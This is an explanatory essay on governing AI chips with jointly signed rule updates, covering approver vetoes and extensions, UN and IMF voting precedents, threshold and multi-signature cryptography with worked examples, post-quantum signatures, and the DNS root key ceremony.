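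An extension signed in good faith can cause a milder version of the problem. Suppose that in March three of the five approvers extend the old rules to the end of June, and in April all five agree on stricter ones. The extension is still valid, so owners can put off the new rules until July. Approvers who expect an agreement soon would do better to extend for a week or two at a time.

Aarne and Petrie suggest two remedies besides requiring more signatures. One is for chips with rollback protection to prove remotely which version they are running. This works for chips that other states know about, but a government could still claim that some chips had gone missing in transit when they were in a secret data centre.

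The other remedy is to keep each approver's private key in a device that records what it has signed. The device, perhaps itself a guarantee processor, would put a serial number or time stamp on every update and extension, and would not sign one that conflicted with an earlier one. *Trustless TEE update. August 24*, a post on the forum of the blockchain research group Flashbots, lists a similar signing device among the functions a secure processor might offer. That device would use a permanent counter to prevent the signing of contradictory statements. Serial numbers could also expose a fraud that the device failed to prevent. If an approver's published signatures jumped from 41 to 43, the other approvers would ask to see number 42.

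But this depends on every copy of the key being inside such a device, and a careful government will want backups. Petrie and Aarne say that anyone can prove an approver signed an update by showing the signature, but proving that it did not sign one would probably take evidence from every device that contains its key. They leave the details to further research. Until somebody works them out, a majority requirement and remote proof of the version seem to be the practical defences. An approver that cheated would also risk exposure, because the secret extension would carry the approver's signature and a single engineer with a copy could reveal it.

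### Giving up the veto

The main alternative to unanimity is to let a supermajority of the approvers change the rules. If any four of the five could do so, no single government could block a limit that the rest thought urgent. But the four could also impose a limit aimed at the fifth. Aarne and Petrie give the example of rules that slow down a type of chip or AI model used mainly in one country, either because of a political dispute or to force a leading state to share its technology. They expect major states to insist on a veto for this reason.

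On the other side, they argue that a supermajority that can overrule one state can stop that state from gathering too much power, and that governments might accept the risk of being overruled if they were unsure which of them it would happen to. This seems more persuasive for middle-sized states than for the two or three that already lead in AI, which can make a good guess about who would be overruled.

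Weighted votes allow a compromise. For example, each of the two great powers could have three votes and the other three approvers one each, with seven of the nine votes required for a change. Blocking a change would then take 9 − 7 + 1, or three votes, so either great power could do it alone, and the other three approvers could do it together. The great powers would have six votes between them, so they would need at least one other approver to pass a change. The chip would add up votes instead of counting signers, which is a small change to its code.

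Weighted votes make double signing easier, however, because only one government has to break its word. If a new rule needs seven of the nine votes and a conflicting extension needs five, the two groups of signers must share at least three votes (7 + 5 − 9), and a single great power has three. That power could adopt stricter rules with the other great power and one middle-sized state, then extend the old rules with the two approvers that had never signed the new ones.

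Aarne and Petrie think even some large companies might have enough leverage to negotiate a vote. They also mention splitting a state's votes among several independent representatives, though governments would have good reason to make their representatives vote together.

Smaller states might see little point in cooperating with a system that a few powerful ones control. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a bloc of smaller states act as one approver. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) already has shared seats like this. Ethiopia and 16 other African countries share one of the 25 seats on its Executive Board, with 1.40% of the votes, according to Ethiopian Business Review's *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November*.

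Under unanimous signing, a shared seat would have the same veto as a great power. Its members would need a voting rule among themselves. If 17 states shared the seat, nine of them could block a change to the world's AI rules under simple majority, but any one could under unanimity. Cryptography can build such a quorum into the seat's own key, so the chip still checks only one signature from the seat.

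### What vetoes have done at the UN and the IMF

Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, a Security Council decision on anything but procedure needs nine of the fifteen votes, and none of the five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) may vote against it. The major powers made this veto a condition of founding the UN in 1945. The Soviet Union and Russia have since cast well over 100 vetoes, and the United States more than 80. Many protected the country that cast them or a close ally. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution deploring its own invasion of Ukraine, and the United States has vetoed several that demanded a ceasefire in Gaza. The approver with the most dangerous AI projects would probably use a veto over chip rules in the same way.

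The other members cannot take away a permanent member's veto, because every permanent member must ratify an amendment to the UN Charter. A chip regime would be just as hard to reform if every approver had to sign any change to its voting rule, and removing a member would be equally difficult.

The Council has also shown that a member with a veto can end an arrangement by blocking its renewal. Its sanctions on North Korea have no end date, but the panel of experts that monitored them needed a new mandate every year. In March 2024 thirteen members voted to renew the mandate and Russia vetoed it. The panel stopped work at the end of April, while the sanctions formally stayed in force. Russia could end the monitoring alone because the mandate had an expiry date, whereas repealing the sanctions would have required other members' votes. Extension by majority would prevent this, and it is probably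 the most important part of Aarne and Petrie's configuration.

Unanimous signing would be stricter than the Council's veto in that it would not allow abstention. A permanent member that dislikes a resolution can abstain and let it pass, as Russia and China did in 2011 when the Council authorized military action in Libya. A chip cannot distinguish an abstention from a refusal, because either way a signature is missing. A government willing to tolerate a rule it disliked would have to sign it, and might want the treaty to let it record its objections when it signed.

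The IMF weights each member's vote by its financial contribution, called its quota, and requires an 85% majority for its largest decisions, so any member with more than 15% of the vote can block them. Ethiopian Business Review puts the current US share at 16.49%, and no other country comes close to 15%.

In December 2010 the IMF's governors agreed on reforms to give countries such as Brazil, China and Mexico more weight. Key parts needed acceptance by three-fifths of the members, together holding 85% of the votes. The package still had not taken effect more than four years later, when the Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reforms* (2015) reviewed it. The US Congress approved it in December 2015. By 21 January 2016, members with 94.04% of the votes had accepted the amendment, according to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement* (2017). It came into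 force five days later.

In December 2023 the IMF's governors adopted a 50% increase in every member's quota and gave members until November 2024 to consent. No increase takes effect until members with 85% of all quotas have consented (IMF, 2025). The United States has 17.42% of quotas, so the other members, with 82.58%, cannot reach the threshold without it. By late October 2025, 132 members with 72.78% of quotas had consented, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent Under the 16th GRQ*. The Fund's Executive Board has repeatedly extended the deadline, first by six months and eventually to November 2026.

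The United States has delayed this increase without being hostile to it. The increase leaves voting shares and the US veto unchanged, and the president's own budget request asked Congress to approve it, according to the Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform*. In April 2026 the head of the IMF was still hoping that Congress would act that year, Reuters reported in *IMF's Georgieva says finalizing quota review would ensure 'scary' lending firepower* (2026). A government can want a change and gain from it, yet be unable to consent for years because its legislature has other business. Updates that expire every three months would be unworkable if an approver needed a vote in parliament before every signature. The treaty would therefore have to give each government the authority to sign routine updates without a parliamentary vote.

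The IMF kept lending through both delays because the old quotas had no expiry date and the Board could allow more time without an 85% majority. Aarne and Petrie's configuration similarly requires broad agreement to change the rules but less to keep operating under them.

Both institutions have survived with vetoes but have often failed to act when they needed to. For AI chips, the choice depends on whether deadlock or domination would do more harm. Scher and colleagues, who want to halt the development of superintelligence, choose a veto, even though people who fear an AI catastrophe have the most to lose from deadlock. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern their agreement by consensus, and each member could veto decisions made by the agreement's technical body. They try to limit deadlock by keeping the council small. A small council with vetoes is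 probably the best available answer, because a state is unlikely to join if a vote could cut off its use of its own data centres, and an agreement without the leading AI powers would not govern much.

### Making a refusal less damaging

If the major powers keep their vetoes, the designers can still choose what a refusal does to the chips. Aarne and Petrie consider leaving out extensions and accepting that any approver can stop the industry. The argument is that AI development could affect all of humanity, so it should continue only while every major stakeholder consents. This is easier to accept if the veto covers only research and development chips, so that a refusal does not shut down finished models in hospitals or power grids. Even then, an approver that has secretly freed its own research chips gains from refusing, because it can stop its rivals' work and continue its own.

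Chips could also fall back on a permanently approved baseline when their current rules expire. Petrie and colleagues compare this baseline to a bill of rights. It might allow anything on a small cluster of chips, provided the guarantee processors could confirm that the cluster was small and could send out too little data to work as part of a larger one. It might also allow particular jobs that the authorities had signed as safe, such as running a certain model with certain safeguards. If they signed the most popular models, most of the chips that run AI for customers might never need a licence, and only developers would have to apply for one.

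A generous baseline would make extensions unnecessary, since expiry would no longer be a disaster. States could also give up the veto more easily, because a state that disliked a new ruleset could let its chips fall back on the baseline. Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major state would accept this for long if it meant staying out of frontier research. Deciding how much the baseline should allow is also hard. Petrie and Aarne warn that a generous baseline leaves little to govern, while a strict one is hardly better than none. Nobody can withdraw a model's permanent approval, even if the model turns out years later to be dangerous. And if single states could grant these approvals, they could exempt themselves from the common rules.

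Aarne and Petrie also discuss a ratchet, under which the rules can only become looser. The simplest version makes all updates optional, so that owners install only those that let them do more. Nobody would need to fear an abusive rule later, but the approvers could not tighten the rules in response to new evidence of danger or make anyone repair a faulty limit.

A ratchet makes most sense after a serious accident, when governments agree that the danger is real but do not know how large it is. They could begin by forbidding all computation above a moderate size, then permit each type as evidence of its safety came in. The new chips might go first to data centres that only run approved models, and research could move onto them later. If loosening the rules required every approver's signature, the most cautious approver would determine how quickly they loosened, which reverses the usual effect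 of unanimity. Better algorithms would still make the limit less effective, because computations below it could become dangerous.

### What an emergency update needs

In an emergency, the approvers have to sign an update quickly and the chips have to load it quickly. Expiry dates control how long an owner can put off loading it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let the head of its technical body change the limits on training, among other things, immediately and alone if waiting would create a security risk. The change would last thirty days, and extending it would require the consent of every member of the Executive Council. The treaty relies on laws and inspections. If the approvers used the same rule for chips whose updates expire after three months, an owner who had renewed the day before the emergency change could ignore it until it lapsed.

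Shorter lifetimes would solve this problem but make a refusal more powerful. If updates last three months and three of the five approvers refuse an extension, the others may have weeks to negotiate before the chips stop. If updates lasted ten minutes, the interval Dalrymple had in mind for new rules, the same three could stop every chip in the world before the others had time to meet.

One solution might be to agree on the emergency rules in advance. All five approvers would sign a stricter ruleset, perhaps a much lower limit on training that applied equally to everyone, and every chip would store it unused. Any three could then activate it for thirty days, but only all five could renew it. Three approvers could not use this power to write a new rule targeting the other two, because all five would have signed the text beforehand.

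To make sure that every chip reacted to an emergency, the system could broadcast a short message every few minutes confirming that there was none. A chip that missed the message for an hour would switch to the emergency rules and keep running. Each message would need automated signatures from three of the five approvers. Blocking the messages would also take three approvers (5 − 3 + 1), so any group able to impose the emergency rules by withholding signatures could already impose them by signing. The treaty would have to apply the thirty-day limit to emergency rules triggered by missed messages too. A broken transmitter could also trigger the rules when there was no emergency, which would inconvenience everyone.

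The emergency could also be a faulty update that stops chips by mistake, which may well be more common. Because of rollback protection, the approvers would have to reissue the old rules under a higher version number. Data centres would stand idle while five approvers signed, so three could be allowed to reissue the rules. That permission should expire a few days after each update, or three approvers could use it to undo any tightening they had come to regret.

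## Splitting the key: threshold signatures and distributed key generation

The approvers must turn a voting rule, such as three of five, into something a chip can check, and they can do this in three ways.

With multi-signature, each approver signs the update with its own private key and the chip counts the valid signatures, as in Petrie and Aarne's pseudocode. With secret sharing, the approvers hold pieces, called key shares, of a single governance key and assemble the key whenever they want to sign. With a threshold signature, the approvers also hold shares of one key, but each uses its share to compute part of the signature. The parts combine into one ordinary-looking signature without anyone assembling the key.

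| Arrangement | What the chip stores | Can outsiders see who signed? | Is the whole key ever in one place? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-signature | Every approver's public key, and the number k | Yes | There is no joint key; each approver keeps its own |
| Secret sharing | One public key | No | Yes, at creation and at every use |
| Threshold signature | One public key | No | No, provided the approvers created it together |

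Secret sharing alone is a poor way to run a governance key, because whoever controls the machine that assembles the key can keep a copy and sign alone from then on. The others might not notice until a strange update appeared. Secret sharing works better for backups, which is how the managers of the internet's root key use it. For regular signing, the choice is between multi-signature and threshold signatures. Threshold signatures reuse the mathematics of secret sharing, so this section explains that first.

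### Shamir's scheme with small numbers

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in *How to Share a Secret* (1979). It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, three a parabola, and so on. The secret is the height at which the curve crosses the vertical axis, and each share is another point on the curve.

Suppose five approvers want any three of them to be able to recover the secret number 7. All the arithmetic is modulo 17, which means dividing by 17 and keeping the remainder, so 22 becomes 5 and −10 becomes 7. (Real keys use a prime number of about 77 digits.) A dealer picks two more numbers at random, here 2 and 1, and forms the curve f(x) = 7 + 2x + x². Approver 1 receives f(1), approver 2 receives f(2), and so on:

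- f(1) = 10
- f(2) = 15
- f(3) = 22, which becomes 5
- f(4) = 31, which becomes 14
- f(5) = 42, which becomes 8

Three approvers recover the secret by multiplying each of their shares by a weight and adding the results. The weights depend only on which approvers take part. Approver i's weight is found by computing j/(j − i) for each other participant j and multiplying the results. For approvers 1, 2 and 3, the weights are 3, −3 and 1, and the sum is 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 1 × 5 = −10, which is 7 modulo 17. Approvers 3, 4 and 5 would use the weights 10, −15 and 6 and get −112, which is also 7 modulo 17.

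Two approvers who pool their shares learn nothing about the secret's value. Approvers 1 and 2, for example, can work out that the secret equals approver 3's share plus 2, but that share could be any of 17 numbers, so the secret could be too. A faster computer would not help, because the two shares fit all 17 answers equally well.

The weak point is the dealer, who knows the whole secret and could keep a copy or hand out shares that don't lie on one curve. Five rival governments are unlikely to agree on a dealer.

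### Creating the key without a dealer

In distributed key generation, each approver acts as the dealer for its own secret, and the governance key is the sum of these secrets. The procedure below largely follows one that Torben Pedersen published in 1991.

1. Each approver picks a random curve. Approver 1 picks 3 + 5x + 2x², so its own secret is 3.
2. Each approver publishes commitments to the numbers in its curve. A commitment is a fixed public number raised to the power of the hidden one, again keeping only a remainder. With 8 as the public number and 103 as the divisor, approver 1 publishes 8³, 8⁵ and 8², which become 100, 14 and 64. With numbers of realistic size, no known method lets an ordinary computer work backwards from a commitment.
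3. Each approver sends every other approver a point on its curve over an encrypted channel. Approver 2 receives 3 + 5 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 21 from approver 1, which becomes 4.
4. The recipient checks this point against the commitments. Approver 2 computes 8⁴, which becomes 79, and then 100 × 14² × 64⁴, which also becomes 79. If approver 1 had sent 5 instead, the first calculation would have given 14, exposing the error.
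5. A recipient whose check fails publishes a complaint. The accused dealer must then publish the disputed point, so that everyone can check it. If it is wrong, or the dealer stays silent, the others leave that dealer's curve out.
6. Each approver adds up the points it has received, including the one from its own curve. The total is its key share.
7. Everyone multiplies together the published commitments to the five secrets, which gives the public key.

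| Approver | Its curve | Point for approver 1 | Commitment to its secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 + 5x + 2x² | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 11 + x + 4x² | 16 | 23 |
| 3 | 6 + 9x + 15x² | 13 | 9 |
| 4 | 13 + 12x + 6x² | 14 | 30 |
| 5 | 8 + 9x + 8x² | 8 | 61 |

Approver 1's points add up to 61, which becomes 10. The five curves add up to 7 + 2x + x², the same curve as before, so the governance key is 7 and approver 1 has its old share. This time nobody computed the 7, so nobody knows the private key. Everyone still knows the public key, because the commitments multiply to 72, which is 8⁷.

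An approver that publishes its commitments last could choose them after seeing everyone else's, perhaps to cancel out the others' contributions. To guard against this, approvers usually publish hashes of their commitments before anyone reveals the commitments themselves, and prove that they know the secrets behind them.

Complaints would be awkward between governments. If a dealer answers a complaint with a correct point, nobody else can tell whether it sent a wrong one earlier or the recipient invented the complaint. The key is sound either way, but the dispute could still cause a diplomatic incident. Five treaty members could hardly leave one member out of the key, so they would more likely start again.

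### A FROST signature, round by round

FROST is the best-documented threshold signature scheme. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024) specify it in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol*, written for the research arm of the body that sets internet standards. FROST produces Schnorr signatures, a common type with a simple structure. A lone signer picks a secret one-time number, publishes a commitment to it, and hashes the commitment together with the file and the public key to get the challenge. The signature consists of the commitment and a second number, which is the one-time number plus the product of the challenge and the private key.

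Suppose approvers 1, 2 and 3 want to sign an update with the key they have just made.

In the first round, each signer picks two fresh one-time numbers and publishes commitments to them. The protocol mixes each signer's two numbers using a hash of the file and everyone's commitments, so that a dishonest signer cannot piece together a forgery from several sessions running at once. If the three approvers' mixed numbers are 11, 6 and 3, the product of their commitments is 100.

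In the second round, a coordinator sends everyone the file and the list of commitments. Each approver computes the challenge, say 4, multiplies it by its own weight and key share, adds its one-time number, and returns the result.

| Approver | Key share | Weight | One-time number | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 11 | 11 + 4 × 3 × 10 = 131, or 12 |
| 2 | 15 | −3 | 6 | 6 − 4 × 3 × 15 = −174, or 13 |
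| 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 + 4 × 1 × 5 = 23, or 6 |

The coordinator adds 12, 13 and 6 to get 31, which becomes 14. The signature is the pair (100, 14). A chip computes 8¹⁴ and 100 × 72⁴. Both become 34, so it accepts the update. The key shares never left their owners. The explainer *FROST Threshold Signatures* notes that the result is indistinguishable from a regular Schnorr signature, so the chip needs no special code. The coordinator learns no secrets, but it could send a different file from the one the governments discussed, so each approver has to check the file it receives before answering.

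Suppose approver 2 publishes its commitments and then goes silent. Approvers 1 and 3 cannot finish, even if approver 4 offers to step in, because the challenge depends on approver 2's commitments and the weights 3, −3 and 1 hold only for approvers 1, 2 and 3. They have to start a new session with approver 4, fresh one-time numbers, and the weights 2, −2 and 1. If approver 2 instead returns a wrong number, the coordinator can find the bad contribution by checking each one against the commitments. A saboteur can therefore spoil a session, but the others can tell which approver it was and, unless the rule requires all five, leave it out next time.

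Keeping one-time numbers from an abandoned session is dangerous. If an approver answers two different challenges with the same one-time number, anyone who sees both answers can subtract one from the other and solve for the approver's key share. Many ordinary signing programs derive the one-time number from the file, so that signing the same file twice gives the same result. IRTF's early draft *Two-Round Threshold Schnorr Signatures with FROST* (2022) rules this out because even one malicious participant could then recover the key. A signing device restored from an old backup might also accidentally reuse a one-time number.

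Multi-signature requires less coordination than a threshold scheme such as FROST. Two governments can sign on Monday, and their signatures are still valid when a third approves on Thursday. FROST needs all its signers to respond within one session, which is harder for ministries than for servers.

The FROST specification does not prescribe how to generate the key, and it describes a trusted dealer in an appendix. A treaty that required only FROST would allow one party to create the whole key, so it would also have to require distributed key generation.

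### What a single signature hides

Threshold signatures save little storage on the chip. The table at the start of this section shows the chip storing one key instead of five, but a chip that uses five keys can store a single hash of the whole list, as Caliptra does.

The loss of accountability matters more. Under multi-signature, a secret extension of old rules carries the signature of each party that approved it. With FROST, the signature shows only that three of the five approvers signed, so each of the five could deny involvement. Some governments might like this because it shields them from pressure over an unpopular vote, but it looks like a serious defect in an arrangement between rivals.

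*Introducing Pebble* (Lapiha, 2026) describes an extension to a commercial threshold scheme that ties the identity of the signing group to a standard signature without changing the signature's format. A treaty could adopt something similar, though its approvers would have to trust a much newer design.

Threshold signatures also make it harder to set different quorums for changing and extending the rules. Under multi-signature, the chip only has to require a different number of signatures for each. With threshold signatures, the approvers would have to generate one key for changes and another for extensions, and the chip would have to check that the right key was used.

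A threshold signature does make it easier to change members, because they can issue new shares of the same key without touching the chips.

### A quorum inside each of two rivals

A simple quorum treats all shares alike, which can be wrong when their holders belong to opposing sides. Suppose two states each appoint three officials and require any four of the six to sign. Three officials from one state and one defector from the other could then produce a valid signature.

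Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories (a US nuclear weapons laboratory), addressed this problem at a cryptography conference in 1988. In his "compartmented" scheme, an action needs a quorum from every group, and extra people from one group cannot make up for missing people in another. One of his examples was an action controlled by a treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union.

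The arithmetic needs only one more step. To split the key 7 between state A and state B, choose two numbers that add up to it modulo 17, say 15 for A and 9 for B. Each state then uses Shamir's scheme to divide its number among three officials, any two of whom can recover it:

- A uses the line 15 + 4x, so its officials hold 2, 6 and 10.
- B uses the line 9 + 6x, so its officials hold 15, 4 and 10.

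The first two officials in either state can recover that state's number by doubling the first share and subtracting the second, modulo 17. A's officials get 2 × 2 − 6 = −2, which reduces to 15. B's get 2 × 15 − 4 = 26, which reduces to 9. The key is the sum of the two numbers, 24, which reduces to 7. If all three of A's officials conspire with one of B's, they have A's number but learn nothing about B's, so the key could still be any of the 17 possibilities.

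AI chips can achieve the same effect more simply if each state generates its own threshold key among its own officials and each chip requires one signature from each state. This also lets each government choose its internal quorum without consulting the other.

An internal quorum protects against a rogue official or a stolen device, but not against a government that orders all its officials to sign. The other state also cannot tell from the signature whether the quorum exists.

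### Signatures for chips that stay in use for years

FROST, RSA and the elliptic-curve signatures in common use all depend on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. Splitting the key gives no protection against this, because an attacker with such a computer could compute the private key from the public key, which is in every chip, without stealing any shares.

Most software can switch to a new algorithm in an ordinary update, but a chip's permanent boot program often cannot. For this reason, according to *NSA Announces Update to Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0* (2024) by Entrust, a seller of security equipment, the US National Security Agency (NSA) put firmware signing first in its timetable for moving to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. The agency wanted the transition to begin immediately and finish by 2030.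 Its approved list, which Stern (2026) presented, has ML-DSA-87 for signatures in general, the strongest version of a signature standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The list also allows two schemes built only from hashes, LMS and XMSS, for firmware.

On 2 December 2026 the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption and warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*). An AI chip with a single older algorithm built permanently into it would fit that description.

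Three days later, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies are moving their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. They did not name the affected algorithms, so it is unclear whether the weaknesses extend to signatures of the kind FROST makes.

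Who knows about the weaknesses also matters for joint custody. The companies reported them to the US government and restricted access to the details. If a governance key depended on an affected algorithm, one approver might learn how to forge the others' signatures while the others still trusted those signatures. Requiring more approvers would not prevent this, which is a good reason to start with post-quantum signatures even though no large quantum computer exists yet.

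ML-DSA relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in a space with more than a thousand dimensions. In November, Anthropic shared a new quantum attack on some lattice problems, which a group of cryptographers reviewed in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The attack needs vastly more computation to break ML-DSA as it stands than the best earlier attacks, which were already far beyond reach. But the group expects the attack to improve, and recommends using the highest security level an application can support, combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, and designing systems so that a scheme can be replaced quickly.

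### Why ML-DSA is hard to split

Signing with ML-DSA is a little like signing with Schnorr. The signer combines a one-time secret with a challenge and the private key, but in ML-DSA the numbers in the result must be small. If they are too large, they could leak information about the key, so the signer discards the attempt and tries again, often several times.

This causes two problems for a group of signers. Shamir's weights are harmless in FROST, where the arithmetic is modulo a prime, but in ML-DSA they can turn small numbers into huge ones. The signers also have to decide together whether to discard an attempt, without revealing a discarded result to one another.

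Celi, del Pino and colleagues, in *Efficient Threshold ML-DSA*, avoid the weights by giving approvers overlapping pieces of the key. For a two-of-three quorum, the key is the sum of three pieces, and each approver holds two of them. Any two approvers together hold all three pieces, but one approver alone lacks one. To sign, two approvers divide the pieces so that each piece counts once, and each approver checks that its own part of the result is small enough before revealing it. An attempt takes three rounds and succeeds at least half the time. Any chip that can check ML-DSA signatures accepts the result.

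The number of pieces grows quickly. A three-of-five quorum needs ten, and each approver holds six. In the weakest version of ML-DSA, each attempt requires about 74 kilobytes of communication per signer for three of five, 157 for four of five, and 84 for five of five. Celi and colleagues recommend the scheme for up to six parties. Seven would need up to 6 megabytes and eight up to 70. Those limits matter for web servers, which sign constantly, but a treaty body that signs four times a year could easily send 70 megabytes, so seven or eight approvers seem feasible, though not twenty. The approvers can also be far apart, since machines in Taipei, Virginia and London completed a four-of-six attempt in about three quarters of a second.

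Other designs support any number of signers but make stronger assumptions:

| Scheme | Practical number of signers | What it assumes | Rounds of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celi and colleagues | About six | Fewer than k approvers are dishonest | 3 per attempt |
| Quorus | Any | Most of the signers are honest | 23 to 79 on average, with five signers |
| TALUS | Any | Most of the signers are honest, or all trust a secure processor | 2, or 1 with the secure processor, after preparation |

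*Quorus* (Bienstock, de Castro and colleagues) uses general methods for computing on shared secrets, and proves that ML-DSA stays secure if the signers reveal certain parts of a failed attempt. The signers can therefore compute the hash openly, since computing it on shared secrets would be impractical. *TALUS* (Kao and Chang, 2026) reduces the number of communication rounds.

An honest majority is a bad assumption for rival states that want a veto, though it is reasonable for a bank running five servers. With five approvers, any three who colluded could recover the key, so schemes that make this assumption cannot enforce a rule that needs four or five signatures. The version of TALUS that relies on a secure processor avoids this problem only if every government trusts the processor's maker. Of the three designs, only the one by Celi and colleagues fits the unanimous rule changes that Aarne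 and Petrie propose.

Kao and Chang also prove a limit on one class of threshold ML-DSA schemes, in which the signers reveal the sum of their one-time secrets. An attacker can recover the key after about a billion (2³⁰) signatures. At one signature every ten minutes, that would take about 20,000 years, but a body that signed a separate monthly licence for each of ten million chips would reach that number in about nine years.

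None of these schemes is a standard. In January, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invited teams to submit threshold schemes so that NIST could collect reference material. By October, NIST had received 60 preview write-ups, including ones for FROST, three threshold versions of ML-DSA and a couple of designs for hash-based signatures. Teams still had to submit full specifications and open-source code, and NIST had not set the deadlines. Negotiators drafting a treaty in 2027 would almost certainly have to choose a scheme before NIST finished evaluating the submissions.

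### Why multi-signature may be simpler

With multi-signature, each approver can use standard ML-DSA today, in a device it chooses. Five ML-DSA-87 signatures total about 23 kilobytes, which is small compared with a firmware file. No approver has to trust a new protocol or be online at the same time as the others.

Multi-signature also makes it easy to follow the cryptographers' advice about combining schemes. Each approver could attach both an ML-DSA signature and a hash-based one, and the chip would require both. A breakthrough against lattice-based schemes like ML-DSA would then not be enough to forge an update. Threshold signatures would require splitting a hash-based key too, and hash functions have no convenient structure for adding signers' contributions together.

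One clear advantage of threshold signatures is that they work with chips that can store only one public key, including many already in data centres. How easily the approvers could split the signing key depends on its type. Among the older schemes, Silence Laboratories' *PQ Signatures* ranks BLS, which is popular with blockchains, as almost trivial to split, followed by Schnorr and then the common elliptic-curve scheme ECDSA, which takes more effort. With RSA, joint signing is efficient, but generating the key jointly is very complex.

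A chipmaker could instead split the private key it already has. Celi and colleagues show how to do this for ML-DSA with a modest loss of security, and existing chips would accept the resulting signatures. But the chipmaker once held the whole key, and it cannot prove mathematically that it deleted every copy.

The best arrangement for a new chip therefore seems to be multi-signature among states, with a threshold key within any state or bloc that wants to divide its own authority.

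### Two deployments

The League of Entropy is a group of organizations that jointly publishes random numbers. Cloudflare, Protocol Labs, Kudelski Security, the Swiss university EPFL and the University of Chile founded it in 2019, and others have joined since. People use the numbers for lotteries, audits and blockchains, where nobody should be able to predict or choose the result.

Each member runs the software, called drand, on servers it controls. The members created the key by distributed key generation. Every 30 seconds on the original network, each server signs the current round number with its share of the key. Once enough partial signatures arrive, anyone can combine them into a full signature, and the hash of that signature is the random number. Each round has only one valid signature under the threshold key, so no member can steer the outcome. The service also keeps running if some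 members go offline. The group has added and removed members while keeping the same public key.

At that rate drand makes more than a million joint signatures a year, which is strong evidence that the cryptography works among independent organizations. It is weaker evidence that joint signing would work under a treaty, because drand's servers sign automatically, without anyone approving the content, and no member gains much by refusing. If enough members secretly pooled their shares, they could predict future numbers, and nobody could tell from the signatures.

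Multichain, a service that moved cryptocurrency between blockchains, also advertised distributed keys. Its customers understood that separate servers held the shares and had to work together to release any money. In May 2023 Chinese police detained its chief executive, known as Zhaojun, and took his computers, phones and hardware wallets. In July more than $120 million left the service without explanation. The company then announced that all the servers had been running under Zhaojun's personal cloud account and that the rest of the team could not get into them, and it shut down.

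One person who controls three of the shares can defeat a three-of-five quorum without breaking the threshold cryptography, and the protocol cannot detect this. Distributed key generation among five servers works the same way whether they belong to five governments or to one person. Multi-signature has the same weakness, since anyone can create five key pairs on one laptop and label them with the names of five countries. Before they rely on a quorum, the approvers have to see each key or share created in a device whose owner they can identify, and have some way of knowing that it has stayed there.

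## Running the signing: lessons from the internet's root key ceremony

A key ceremony is a scripted, witnessed and recorded session in which people create or use an important private key. The best-documented ones protect the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Since 2010, volunteers from around the world have taken part whenever the system's most important key is used. Their ceremonies offer good lessons about running a governance key in practice, but much less about sharing power over one, because the volunteers have no say over what the DNS key signs.

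### What the root key signs

The root zone is the top level of the DNS, a file that lists the servers for every top-level domain, such as .org or .jp. An attacker who intercepts a lookup can send back a false address, so the DNS uses signatures to let computers detect forgeries. A signature in the root zone covers the key for .org, a signature in .org covers the key for example.org, and so on. Resolvers, the servers that look up names for other computers, start checking from one public key that they store in advance. A resolver is therefore in much the same position as an AI chip with a public key burned into its fuses.

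Two organizations sign the root zone. ICANN, a Californian nonprofit that coordinates the internet's names and addresses, holds the root key (the key signing key, or KSK) and uses it only to sign other keys. Verisign, an American company, holds a working key and uses it to sign the contents of the zone whenever they change. The root key is difficult to change because every resolver that checks signatures has to update its copy, as CircleID's *Verisign’s Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains. Verisign can easily change the working key and does so every three months. Each replacement needs a signature from the root key, so ICANN holds about four ceremonies a year.

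### Inside a ceremony

ICANN normally holds the ceremony alternately at two guarded sites, in Virginia and California. Each site keeps its hardware security modules (HSMs) offline in a safe. HSMs are tamper-resistant devices that store a private key and sign with it.

ICANN's staff do most of the work. A ceremony administrator carries out the script, while colleagues open the safes and act as internal witnesses. Outsiders called trusted community representatives also take part. Seven serve as Crypto Officers at each site, and the staff need some of them to activate an HSM. Another seven keep pieces of a recovery key. All are volunteers, and the eight ICANN appointed in November 2025 come from four continents, according to NicNames' *Strengthening Root DNSSEC* (2025).

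A Crypto Officer has an ordinary metal key to a safe deposit box at the site. The box contains a smart card that helps activate the HSM. Schlyter's *Root Zone KSK Ceremonies* (2010) describes a design in which opening the box also takes a second key, which the administrator holds.

A typical ceremony goes like this:

1. Staff open the safes and take out an HSM, a laptop, and a disc with the laptop's operating system. The participants inspect the sealed bags and check their serial numbers.
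2. At least three Crypto Officers open their boxes with the administrator and take out their cards.
3. The administrator starts the laptop from the disc, connects it to the HSM by cable, and uses the cards one at a time to activate the HSM.
4. The administrator loads a file from Verisign that lists the public keys for the coming quarter.
5. The laptop displays the file's hash as 32 words, which in one case began "ringbolt sardonic preshrunk dinosaur". A Verisign employee, whose identity the staff have checked, reads out the words from Verisign's own copy, and everyone compares them with the screen.
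6. If the words match, the administrator tells the program to sign. The HSM signs nine sets of keys, one for each ten-day slot in the quarter.
7. Staff copy the signatures to a USB stick, shut everything down, and seal it in new bags. They usually send the signatures to Verisign the next day.

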